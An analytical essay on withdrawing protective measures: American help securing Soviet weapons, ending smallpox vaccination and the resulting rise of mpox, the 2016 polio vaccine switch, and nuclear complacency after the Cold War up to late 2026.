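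It is less clear whether keeping the weapons would have saved Ukraine. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1993 that a nuclear deterrent was Ukraine's best protection against Russia. But Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plant to maintain the warheads as they aged. Ukrainian engineers could probably have taken control of some of them eventually, but Ukraine would have risked a Russian attack while they tried, as well as the loss of Western aid. The bargain may well have been the best available in 1994, but any country now asked to give up nuclear weapons for similar assurances has good reason to refuse.

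DTRA's scorecard listed Belarus as free of nuclear weapons, but Belarus has since gone back on its side of the arrangement. In 2022 it removed the commitment to be nuclear-free from its constitution, and the next year Russia and Belarus said that Russian nuclear weapons had arrived there. In public health terms, nuclear weapons had been eliminated from Belarus, which means they were gone from one area but could return, rather than eradicated, which would mean they were permanently gone worldwide.

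### The case against the programme

Critics' most general objection was that American aid left Russia with more of its own money for new weapons. A Cato Institute paper called the act a wasteful and dangerous illusion. The objection is sound only for work that Russia would otherwise have paid for itself. If Russia would have spent $20 million on a job for which the United States paid $100 million, the aid freed only $20 million. In the early 1990s Russia could barely pay its soldiers, so the aid probably freed little money. Much of the aid also came as equipment and contractors rather than cash. The objection was stronger by the mid-2000s, when oil had made Russia much richer.

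American officials often could not see what they were paying to protect. Russia kept them out of many buildings in its nuclear weapons complex and several military biology laboratories, which mattered because the Soviet Union had secretly worked on smallpox. Defenders of the programme replied that partial access was better than none and, as Russian negotiators also argued, that the United States would not have let Russian officials move freely through its own weapons plants. Both replies are fair, but they do not address the security of the buildings American officials could not enter.

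The clearest waste came from relying on Russian promises when building facilities. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant at Krasnoyarsk to dispose of liquid rocket fuel. In 2002, when the plant was ready, Russia revealed that it had already used the fuel to launch satellites. The Pentagon spent about another $100 million designing a plant to burn solid rocket motors, but local opposition stopped the project.

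The Mayak storage building in the Urals is a less obvious case. The United States spent $484 million on the building and its containers, which can hold material from 25,000 warheads. Builders finished it in December 2003, but Russia brought no material until July 2006 and then planned to store only about 25 tonnes of plutonium. At 4 kilograms a warhead, that would fill a quarter of the space. Even so, the plutonium inside is far better protected than before. After Krasnoyarsk, the Pentagon demanded firmer written commitments before it built anything, and it could have demanded them earlier.

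No one is known to have stolen a complete Soviet warhead. This is encouraging, but it can't show how much the programme achieved, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. The evidence is better for particular projects, such as the removal of uranium from a warehouse at Ust-Kamenogorsk. That uranium can no longer be stolen from there, whether or not anyone would have tried.

### The end of cooperation

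In mid-2012 the United States proposed extending the agreement that protected its contractors in Russia from taxes and lawsuits. In October Russia said it would let the agreement lapse. It could now pay for the work itself and no longer wanted foreigners at its military sites. The agreement expired in June 2013, and work with the Russian defence ministry on missiles, warheads and chemical weapons stopped.

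The two countries signed a narrower protocol so the Energy Department could continue to help protect nuclear material. Then Russia seized Crimea, and late in 2014 it told the United States it would accept no more help securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. Congress barred new spending on such work in Russia the following year, unless the energy secretary granted a waiver.

On DTRA's figures, Russia still had to eliminate 362 land-based missiles, 162 mobile launchers and seven submarines to reach the 2018 targets. It had the money and a treaty obligation to cut its forces, so security at the sites was a greater worry. Cameras and alarms break, and guards grow careless. The United States had trained Russian staff and set up maintenance centres, but since 2014 it has not been able to check whether anyone keeps the equipment working. The absence of reported thefts since then is weaker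 evidence that the sites are secure than it was when Americans regularly visited them.

The plutonium agreement also failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, enough in total for about 17,000 warheads. Both planned to turn it into reactor fuel, which would make it much harder to use in weapons. The American fuel plant in South Carolina ran billions of dollars over budget, and the Obama administration decided to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that the United States could dig it up again. President Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016 and made demands that went far beyond plutonium, including an end to American sanctions. In October 2025 he signed a law withdrawing from the agreement. Neither country has disposed of its 34 tonnes.

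The American programme still exists, but it now does mostly different work. Congress first let it work outside the former Soviet Union in 2003, and it has since helped to destroy chemical weapons in Albania, Libya and Syria. By 2016, $264.6 million of the Pentagon's $358.5 million request for the programme was for biological work, such as safer laboratories and better detection of outbreaks in Africa and Asia.

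The Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) puts the programme's budget at $282.8 million for 2026 and asks for $221.3 million for 2027, a cut of 22 per cent. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, says it wants allies to carry more of the burden. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* reports that the administration has also proposed cutting money and staff for the Energy Department's work against the spread of nuclear weapons.

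## Withdrawing protection: smallpox vaccination and the polio vaccine switch

American help in guarding Russia's nuclear sites ended in a political quarrel, without any finding that the sites were safe. Health authorities, by contrast, ended smallpox vaccination after experts had certified that the disease was gone, and in 2016 they removed type 2 from the oral polio vaccine after a commission had certified that wild poliovirus type 2 was eradicated. Both certifications have held. But each vaccine had also protected people against related viruses that were still circulating, which the certifications did not cover.

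### The benefits of stopping smallpox vaccination

Routine smallpox vaccination was expensive. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, estimates that industrialised countries spent about $350 million in 1967 on keeping smallpox out. Developing countries spent roughly another $50 million on vaccination. The whole eradication campaign cost less than $300 million over 13 years. The figure for industrialised countries is rough because it is extrapolated from a single American study, but the campaign would have been good value even if the true figure were much lower.

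The vaccine also injured people. Americans received 14.2 million smallpox vaccinations in 1968. About 8,000 people had complications that needed medical attention, 238 went to hospital and nine died, or about one death for every 1.6 million vaccinations. The United States had no smallpox of its own by then, so all this harm came from guarding against imported cases.

Governments could weigh these costs before smallpox was declared eradicated worldwide. The United States ended routine vaccination of children in 1972, while smallpox was still spreading in Asia and Africa. But the commission for South America wanted vaccination to continue after the disease had gone.

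### Monkeypox in an unvaccinated population

Smallpox vaccine also protects against monkeypox virus, which people catch from infected animals and from one another. The commission that certified smallpox eradication knew this but concluded that preventing monkeypox did not justify continued vaccination. As a precaution, WHO planned to keep looking for monkeypox in west and central Africa until at least 1985.

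From 1981 to 1986, a WHO-supported programme searched for human monkeypox cases and paid people to report them. Researchers used the results to model how the virus would spread once nobody was vaccinated against smallpox, and concluded that it was very unlikely to sustain itself in people. The search then ended, and reports were patchy for years. In *Outbreak of human monkeypox, Democratic Republic of Congo, 1996 to 1997*, Hutin, Williams and colleagues (2001) described 88 cases in 12 villages and noted that the end of vaccination had left more people susceptible. They still thought the virus spread too poorly between people to sustain itself.

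The best measurement of the change comes from Rimoin, Mulembakani and colleagues (2010), in *Major increase in human monkeypox incidence 30 years after smallpox vaccination campaigns*. Between November 2005 and November 2007 they searched for cases in nine health zones of Sankuru, a forested district in the centre of the DRC, and confirmed 760 in the laboratory. The 1980s search had also covered one of these zones, Kole, where the yearly rate had since risen from 0.72 to 14.42 cases per 10,000 people. That is about a twentyfold increase, with a margin of error from 14-fold to 29-fold.

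Vaccination still protected people more than 25 years later. Among those born before 1980, people with a vaccination scar had about a fifth of the risk of people without one. Over 90 per cent of the patients had been born after the campaigns ended.

The twentyfold figure is for Kole alone, which had the highest rate of the nine zones. The researchers had chosen Sankuru partly because most reported outbreaks since 1996 had come from there, so the rise across the whole country may have been smaller. But the 1980s programme had more money and staff and offered a reward of about $90 a case. Rimoin and colleagues therefore think they missed more cases than the earlier programme did, and that the true rise in the area was probably larger.

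It is harder to say how much of the rise came from ending vaccination. If a vaccine prevents a share *e* of cases among people who receive it, and a share *v* of the population has had it, the average risk is 1 − *ev* times what it would be without vaccination. The vaccine gave about 85 per cent protection in the 1980s. The vaccinated share of the region's population fell from 84.7 per cent in 1981 to 24.5 per cent, so the average risk rose a little under threefold, from 0.28 to 0.79 of its unvaccinated level.

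Immunity also limits spread from person to person. Suppose a patient in a wholly unvaccinated population would infect *R* others on average. If some people are vaccinated, each infection from an animal leads to 1/(1 − *R*(1 − *ev*)) cases in all. If *R* is 0.8, the total rise is about sixfold, but if *R* is 1.1 it is about fifteenfold. An *R* above 1 would also mean the virus could eventually sustain itself in people, contrary to the 1980s model. The study could not separate infections caught from animals from those caught from people. War and poverty had also made villagers rely more on hunting monkeys and squirrels, which would have raised cases even if vaccination had continued.

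Monkeypox cases also rose in Nigeria, from three confirmed or probable cases in the 1970s to 181 in 2017–2019, according to *The changing epidemiology of human monkeypox*, a systematic review. The review argues that better reporting alone cannot explain the increases in Nigeria and the DRC. But *Emergence of Monkeypox as the Most Important Orthopoxvirus Infection in Humans* warns that much of the data is incomplete or unconfirmed.

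### The mpox emergencies

In 2022 mpox spread from person to person across much of the world, mainly through sexual contact. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern that July and ended it in May 2023. It declared another in August 2024, when a different strain was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and neighbouring countries, and ended that one in September 2025. Mpox had not disappeared when WHO ended either emergency. The second began only 15 months after the first ended, but this does not prove that WHO ended the first too soon, since the two mostly involved different strains.

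WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026) reports 190,683 confirmed mpox cases and 529 deaths in 145 countries and territories from January 2022 to 31 July 2026. These totals leave out patients who had no laboratory test, which matters most in the DRC, where the authorities have long reported mainly suspected cases.

Even so, the deaths, about 115 a year, do not show that ending smallpox vaccination was a mistake. Vaccinating the roughly 130 million children born each year would cause about 80 deaths a year if the vaccine killed as often as it did in the United States in 1968. The comparison is too crude to settle the question, but it suggests that vaccinating everyone against mpox with the old vaccine would make little sense. The case for protecting the people most exposed is much stronger.

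Rimoin and colleagues complained in 2010 that rich countries were stockpiling smallpox vaccine against a terrorist attack while no country took responsibility for mpox in rural Africa. On 27 August 2026, 46 years after the world agreed to stop smallpox vaccination, international agencies launched a global stockpile of mpox vaccine open to every country. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, pays for the stockpile. Its chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said that lower-income countries had been left behind in the 2022 outbreak.

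### Why type 2 came out of the polio vaccine

Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus. Vaccinated children pass it on, which immunises some of the people around them. But where many people lack immunity, the vaccine virus can keep spreading until it can cause paralysis again. Doctors call this form of the virus circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. More rarely, the vaccine paralyses a child who received it.

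The vaccine originally covered all three types of poliovirus. Once wild type 2 was gone, the type 2 component protected children mainly against viruses descended from the vaccine. *OPV Cessation*, a page by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, attributes to type 2 over 90 per cent of cases from circulating vaccine-derived virus and up to 38 per cent of cases in which the vaccine caused paralysis directly.

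In April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to an oral vaccine against types 1 and 3 only. They did so within two weeks of one another, because type 2 virus from a country still using the old vaccine could have spread to neighbours that had stopped. Countries were also supposed to add at least one dose of injected vaccine, which contains killed virus of all three types and cannot start an outbreak.

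GPEI had set conditions in advance for the switch from the three-type oral vaccine (tOPV) to the two-type one (bOPV), and early reviews reported that countries had largely met them. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) was much less favourable.

| Condition | Position at the time of the switch |
|---|---|
| Certification that wild type 2 was gone | Met in September 2015 |
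| Enough two-type vaccine for every country | Met |
| No persistent outbreak of vaccine-derived type 2 | Missed; Nigeria reported an outbreak in late April 2016, and others were spreading undetected |
| At least one dose of injected vaccine in every country's routine programme | Missed; GPEI had secured only about half the doses it needed |
| An emergency stock of type 2 vaccine, planned at 750 million doses | Missed; GPEI bought 519 million |
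| Routine coverage rising by 10 per cent a year in the highest-risk countries | Missed |
| Destruction of all leftover three-type vaccine | Missed; most countries checked fewer than 30 per cent of local health facilities |

By 2015 GPEI knew that injected vaccine would run short, but it went ahead with the switch and sent the available doses to the countries it thought most at risk. Angola and Ghana, which had no history of type 2 outbreaks, had to wait for it. Angola later had more than 140 cases and Ghana had 33.

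### What followed the switch

For two years the results looked good, with outbreaks in only four countries. Then cases jumped from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth. By May 2024, vaccine-derived type 2 had spread to 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children, and GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks. Type 2 paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects, so these cases imply more than six million infections.

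Molodecky and Sutter call the switch a failure. A draft that GPEI published in April 2024 had called it an "unqualified failure". GPEI commissioned the evaluation and the CDC, one of its partners, paid for it, so such a harsh verdict is unlikely to reflect bias against the programme.

The fairest test compares the switch with what would have happened if countries had kept the old vaccine. Before the switch, type 2 outbreaks paralysed about 50 children a year, which would come to 400 over eight years. The evaluation estimates that the old vaccine also directly caused 200 to 400 cases of paralysis a year. If type 2 caused 38 per cent of the higher figure, removing it prevented about 1,200 cases in eight years. Outbreaks after the switch caused roughly 2,900 more cases than the earlier rate would have produced, so the switch probably did more harm than good over this period. This estimate assumes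 that outbreaks would have continued at their earlier rate, which nobody can know.

Molodecky and Sutter mostly blame slow, small or careless vaccination campaigns after outbreaks began. In the fourth year, 42 per cent of detections were in areas that the country's recent campaigns had left out. For 44 per cent, the next campaign came more than three months after GPEI's headquarters learned of the virus. Pakistan and Syria stopped their first outbreaks with large campaigns, but Nigeria and the DRC did not.

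Emergency campaigns used the live type 2 vaccine because it was the best at stopping type 2 from spreading, but it could start a new outbreak if a campaign missed too many children. Used widely enough, it stopped the outbreak. The DRC had 26 separate outbreaks after the switch, and 22 of them came from vaccine used within the country. A more stable version of the vaccine arrived in 2021, and many countries delayed their campaigns to wait for it. By May 2024 it too had started at least 15 outbreaks, though these had caused only 94 cases.

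Injected vaccine could have prevented much of the paralysis. In Egypt, where routine coverage was above 95 per cent, type 2 poliovirus was detected in sewage for about two years without paralysing anyone. The DRC, where coverage was as low as 38 per cent, had more than 700 cases.

### Reserves and the chance to reverse

WHO expected some monkeypox after 1980, and GPEI expected some type 2 outbreaks after 2016. But while monkeypox increased over decades, GPEI had only a few years to correct its mistakes with type 2. Each year's births added children who had never received live type 2 vaccine. Four years after the switch, they made up about four-fifths of all children under five.

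WHO's plans in 1980 included an international reserve of smallpox vaccine. Manufacturers could also make more, so governments could in principle restart vaccination. But Rimoin and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to bring back routine vaccination in rural Congo, where health services were poor. The old vaccine was also unsafe for people with weak immune systems.

GPEI based its emergency stock on a forecast of three outbreaks in the first year and fewer in each later year. The forecast was about right for outbreaks that began with vaccine used before the switch, but it did not allow for responders failing to stop them. By the end of the third year, countries had used more than 200 million doses. Manufacturers had already stopped producing type 2 vaccine in bulk because new rules required the virus to be securely contained. Countries used about 110 million doses in the third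 year and about the same in the fourth, although cases rose more than sixfold. By the time supplies recovered in the fifth year, the virus was widespread.

The containment rules also made it hard to bring back the old three-type vaccine. GPEI had not decided beforehand what would count as failure, so there was no set number of cases at which it had to reconsider. Molodecky and Sutter think a formal review in the second or third year could have led to changes before the virus became entrenched.

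GPEI still plans to withdraw types 1 and 3 from the oral vaccine. A mistake would do more harm next time, since an infection with type 1 is about ten times as likely to cause paralysis as one with type 2. The evaluation recommends that GPEI first end all persistent outbreaks and show that it can stop new ones within six months after they become persistent. GPEI should also define failure in advance, and keep buying emergency vaccine for more than five years after the withdrawal so that factories stay open. In 2024 Molodecky and Sutter thought these preparations would take at least five years.

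They also suggest withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. GPEI could then halt the withdrawal if the first regions had problems, but those regions would be exposed to live vaccine virus from countries still using it. The two-week switch in 2016 was designed to avoid that danger.

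## Treating nuclear danger as past after the Cold War

GPEI at least wrote down conditions before it took type 2 out of the oral polio vaccine, but nobody did so for ceasing to worry about nuclear war. After 1991, politicians, foundations and the public turned to other problems at different times and for different reasons. The danger had shrunk, but much of what had caused it remained.

### What fell

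The number of warheads fell furthest. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world had about 70,300 in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a drop of 83 per cent. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent treaties for it.

The two governments also made many weapons slower to use. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Its bombers, some of which had stood loaded and ready to take off since the 1950s, would come off alert, as would 450 old missiles due for scrapping under START. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar withdrawals and took 503 Soviet missiles off alert. The changes came quickly because the governments didn't wait for a treaty, but neither could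 inspect what the other had done.

That December the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, moved its Doomsday Clock from 10 to 17 minutes to midnight. The Clock shows how close to catastrophe the magazine's advisers think humanity is. *A new era* (2023), the magazine's reprint of its editorial on the move, explains that the Clock's designers had allowed for only 15 minutes because nobody expected to need more in their lifetimes. Board members at first disagreed about moving the hand so far. The Los Angeles Times' *A Great Leap Backward* (1991) called the move "a cause for cheer".

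This was the closest anyone came to a formal finding that the danger had passed, and it rested on no written test. The Los Angeles Times recalled that the first setting, seven minutes in 1947, was based only on the artist's sense of balance. The magazine's later timeline also overstates what happened in 1991. CNDP's *IT IS 2 MINUTES TO MIDNIGHT*, from an Indian disarmament coalition, reprints the timeline, which credits the two presidents with taking most long-range missiles and bombers off "hair-trigger alert". That was true of the bombers, but about 550 of the 1,000 American land-based missiles and roughly two-thirds of the Soviet ones stayed on alert.

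### What stayed the same

Russia and the United States both kept the option of launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Silos can't move, so a government that waits may lose the missiles inside them. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take less than half as long. After the military has checked the warning, a president may have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch.

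In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Clinton often told audiences afterwards that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children. But neither government could check the other's settings, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes, so this friendly gesture hardly changed how fast either side could attack.

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were still on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American.

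### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had fired 607 scientific rockets since 1962, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), but this one was much bigger, about the size of an American Trident submarine missile. It climbed to 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military command in Europe.

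Russian radar crews reported a possible missile. Even a single missile could look like the start of a nuclear war, because Russian officers had considered that an attacker might explode one warhead at high altitude to blind their radars before sending the rest. On 21 December, Norway had given notice of the launch, with a window of almost four weeks because the scientists had to wait for suitable conditions. The museum believes that the notice never reached Russian officials. According to other accounts, collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), it reached Russia but not the radar crews.

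Within minutes the Russians established that the rocket was no threat to them. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the scare briefly jolted currency markets. The next day Yeltsin announced that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that connects a Russian president with his commanders.

Writers disagree sharply about how close this came to disaster. Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control advocate, wrote that a global nuclear war "almost started by mistake" and that he believed military advisers had told Yeltsin to launch. David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* wrote more cautiously that these "may have been" some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. His article also quoted Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a Russian defence ministry research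 institute and saw no danger at all. A senator had the article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1998).

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rated the incident's danger 3 out of 10 in 2020. He doubted that the alarm had reached Yeltsin and found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene a day later. They may have had motives, since the war in Chechnya had made the army look weak and rival branches of the armed forces were competing for control of the early-warning system. Podvig's view seems to have shifted. Earlier, in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, written ten years after the incident, he thought the alarm had apparently gone all the way up the chain of command. He also noted that Russia had never officially disclosed the details.

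The sceptics have the better case that Russia did not come close to launching. According to Podvig, the Russian system was not designed to respond to a single missile, and the normal procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, heard that the alert never reached the crews at the missile bases. The more alarming accounts depend heavily on Yeltsin's word and on guesses about what his generals advised.

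But even on Podvig's account, a Norwegian research rocket set off a nuclear alarm when relations were unusually friendly, although Norway had announced the launch a month earlier. Chatham House, a research institute in London, compares the incident with one in September 1983, when relations were terrible. A Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, although he thought the warning was about as likely to be real as false.

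If serious false alarms happen *f* times a year, and leaders would respond to each by launching with probability *p*, the chance of a mistaken war in a given year is about *fp* when both numbers are small. As an illustration, one such alarm every ten years and a 1 per cent chance of a launch each time give a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. If better relations cut *p* to a tenth of that level, the risk falls to 0.01 per cent. Better relations make leaders less likely to believe a false alarm, but they do not make radars or satellites more reliable. If relations sour again, *p* can rise within months.

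### How attention declined

Americans had become less worried about nuclear war once before, in the early 1960s. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), cites polls in which 64 per cent named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did so in 1964. The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing for another two decades. Fear returned in the early 1980s, when about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. By the mid-1990s, almost no Americans named nuclear war when pollsters asked this kind of question.

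Public concern has evidently followed crises and treaties more closely than the number of warheads. But these polls are a crude measure, because people asked to name one problem may stop naming nuclear war simply because they now worry more about crime or prices. After 2001, pollsters also asked more about terrorists, North Korea and Iran and less about war with Russia, so no single series covers the whole period well.

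Some experts changed their priorities too. Paul Nitze had spent four decades urging the United States to arm itself against the Soviet Union. According to *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he came to see damage to the global environment as the main threat to the country and concluded that advanced conventional weapons had made the American nuclear arsenal unnecessary. He was still paying attention to nuclear weapons, and his conclusion was more radical than any policy the government was prepared to adopt.

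Private funding declined later. The MacArthur Foundation, the largest private funder of work on nuclear risks, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field by the end of 2023. Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, estimated that total private funding would fall from around $50 million a year to around $30 million. An outside evaluation had found that MacArthur's strategy was unlikely to achieve its main aim of reducing the world's stocks of material for making bombs. The foundation did not claim that the danger had passed, so its exit is poor evidence of complacency.

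Governments kept paying for nuclear weapons after the Cold War. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office projected that American nuclear forces would cost about $60 billion a year over the next decade, roughly 2,000 times what private donors would have left to spend on reducing the danger.

Official expertise also shrank. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command, which had run the bombers and land-based missiles since the 1940s, disbanded in 1992, and commands with many other duties took over its work. In 1999 the government closed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had been independent since 1961, and moved its work into the State Department. Arms control officials no longer had an agency whose director reported directly to the president, though the reorganisation did not necessarily mean their work was neglected.

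### The Air Force's lapses

The best evidence of carelessness comes from the US Air Force, because investigators could compare what its staff did with rules that had not changed.

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with 12 cruise missiles that were due for retirement. None should have carried a nuclear warhead, but six did, and the handlers skipped the checks that would have revealed this. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next morning. A crew there discovered the warheads about nine hours after the bomber landed. Nobody had noticed they were missing in the roughly 36 hours since they left secure storage.

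An Air Force investigation found that staff at Minot had replaced the formal system for tracking missiles with their own informal one. In March 2008 the Pentagon also disclosed that in 2006 it had mistakenly sent Taiwan four nose-cone fuses for nuclear missiles instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. In June 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads and asked a former defence secretary, James Schlesinger, to lead an inquiry.

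Schlesinger's task force reported in September 2008 that the Air Force's commitment to its nuclear work had declined dramatically since the Cold War. It blamed a shortage of money, the loss of senior officers with nuclear experience, and the division of nuclear work among several commands. In a second report, the task force also criticized the Pentagon's civilian and military leaders, many of whom paid little attention to nuclear deterrence. In 2009 the Air Force created a single command for its missiles and nuclear bombers.

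The new command did not solve the problem. In January 2014 investigators looking into drug use discovered that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been texting one another the answers to monthly tests. The investigation eventually implicated nearly 100 officers in the cheating, about half the base's missile crews. Nine commanders lost their posts. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders used perfect scores to decide on promotions, so officers who could have passed honestly cheated to get 100.

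Wider reviews later that year found old equipment, low morale and too few staff. Crews at three bases, responsible for 450 missiles, had been sharing one set of the tools needed to attach warheads and sending it between bases by courier. This was still happening more than six years after the Minot flight, although the Air Force's leaders had already promised to fix the problems.

The end of the Cold War may not have caused all of this. Bruce Blair, who served as a missile officer in the 1970s, recalled that crews helped one another cheat then too. The worst American accidents with nuclear weapons also happened under Strategic Air Command, when few people doubted the importance of the work. In 1966 a B-52 broke up over Palomares in Spain with four hydrogen bombs on board, and another crashed in Greenland in 1968. The Air Force had become less careful by 2007, but it had also stopped flying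 armed bombers around the clock, which probably prevented more accidents than its carelessness caused.

### Whether the fear had been excessive

People are complacent when their attention falls faster than the danger, so a decline in attention doesn't prove complacency. If the danger was much smaller than people had thought, they were right to pay less attention to it.

The political scientist John Mueller argues for this view in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He thinks the major powers avoided war after 1945 mainly because their leaders remembered the Second World War and were satisfied enough with what they had, and that nuclear weapons made little difference. Alarming predictions had repeatedly failed. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said that some nuclear weapons were certain to go off within ten years if the arms race continued. In Mueller's account, weapons are a symptom of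 hostility rather than its cause. Americans do not worry about British warheads, although Britain has enough to destroy every large American city. So when the hostility between Washington and Moscow faded, the weapons mattered less, and both sides got rid of many of them.

Mueller adds that too much fear does harm. The American government used the prospect of an Iraqi nuclear bomb to justify the 2003 invasion, and the war killed far more people than nuclear terrorism has.

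Critics reply that people mistook reduced hostility for reduced capability. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, argued in *My Journey at the Nuclear Brink* (2015) that the danger of a nuclear catastrophe was greater than during the Cold War and that most people did not know it. His comparison is hard to support, since nobody can measure either level of danger. But even without it, he could show that the public had relaxed too far, because the United States and Russia could still destroy each other at short notice.

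Mueller is persuasive that a deliberate attack was unlikely in the 1990s, when neither Russia nor the United States had much reason to start a war. His example of the British warheads works because Britain and the United States have been allies for generations. Russia and the United States were friendly for perhaps 15 years, which is much shorter than the life of the weapons. The Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970, and Kristensen and Korda report that delays to its replacement will keep it in use until at least 2050.

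Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought back open nuclear threats. Mueller's supporters can fairly point out that Russia has fought for more than four years and suffered serious setbacks without using a nuclear weapon. But luck could also explain this, and his argument does little to rule out a launch caused by a false alarm. The politics of the 1990s made it reasonable to fear nuclear weapons less. It was a mistake to let expertise and arms control decay as well, because a government can't rebuild them as fast as an enemy's intentions can change.

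### The position in December 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped exchanging data. Both countries said they still respected the limits, but by the end neither could properly check whether the other did.

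Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argues that extending the treaty would not have helped, because it covered neither Russia's short-range weapons nor China's growing arsenal. Both gaps were real, but letting the treaty lapse closed neither and removed the one legal limit that remained. Kristensen and Korda add that the treaty's declarations had been an official source of data on the American and Russian arsenals, so outsiders now depend more on estimates.

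| Country | All warheads, early 2026 | Available to the military | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 370 | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 190 | About 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | 0 |

These are estimates by Kristensen and colleagues, and several are very uncertain. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they had already retired, so a reader who followed only the total would wrongly think that disarmament was continuing. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

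The restraint on testing has also weakened. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992. In October 2025, after Russia flew a new nuclear-powered cruise missile, Trump ordered American nuclear testing to begin. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions, which flying such a missile does not involve. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that in February an American diplomat accused China of secretly conducting nuclear tests.

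In January, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) set the Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever. The statement called many leaders "complacent and indifferent", and its section on nuclear risk warned that the world was getting used to the danger. The setting can't be compared directly with the 17 minutes of 1991, because since 2007 the magazine has also counted climate change and other threats. The Clock also doesn't track the size of arsenals. It stood at 14 minutes in 1995, when the world had more than 40,000 warheads, over three times as many as now. It mostly reflects whether relations between governments are improving or worsening, so it was bound to look reassuring in 1991.

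Contacts between the nuclear powers continue. On the day New START expired, the American and Russian armed forces agreed to restore high-level talks that had lapsed in 2021. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations on a new treaty should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). He expected them to take a long time.

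On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the same statement 41 years earlier. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations. China still refuses to discuss three-way cuts while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not binding and had no ambitious goals.

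## Preparedness funding after epidemics: the cycle of panic and neglect

Money for dealing with epidemics can disappear within a few years of an epidemic, whereas private money for reducing nuclear danger took decades to decline after the Cold War. Governments spend heavily during an outbreak and promise to be ready next time. Then they let laboratories, staff and supplies run down until another outbreak frightens them into spending again. Public health officials call this the cycle of panic and neglect.

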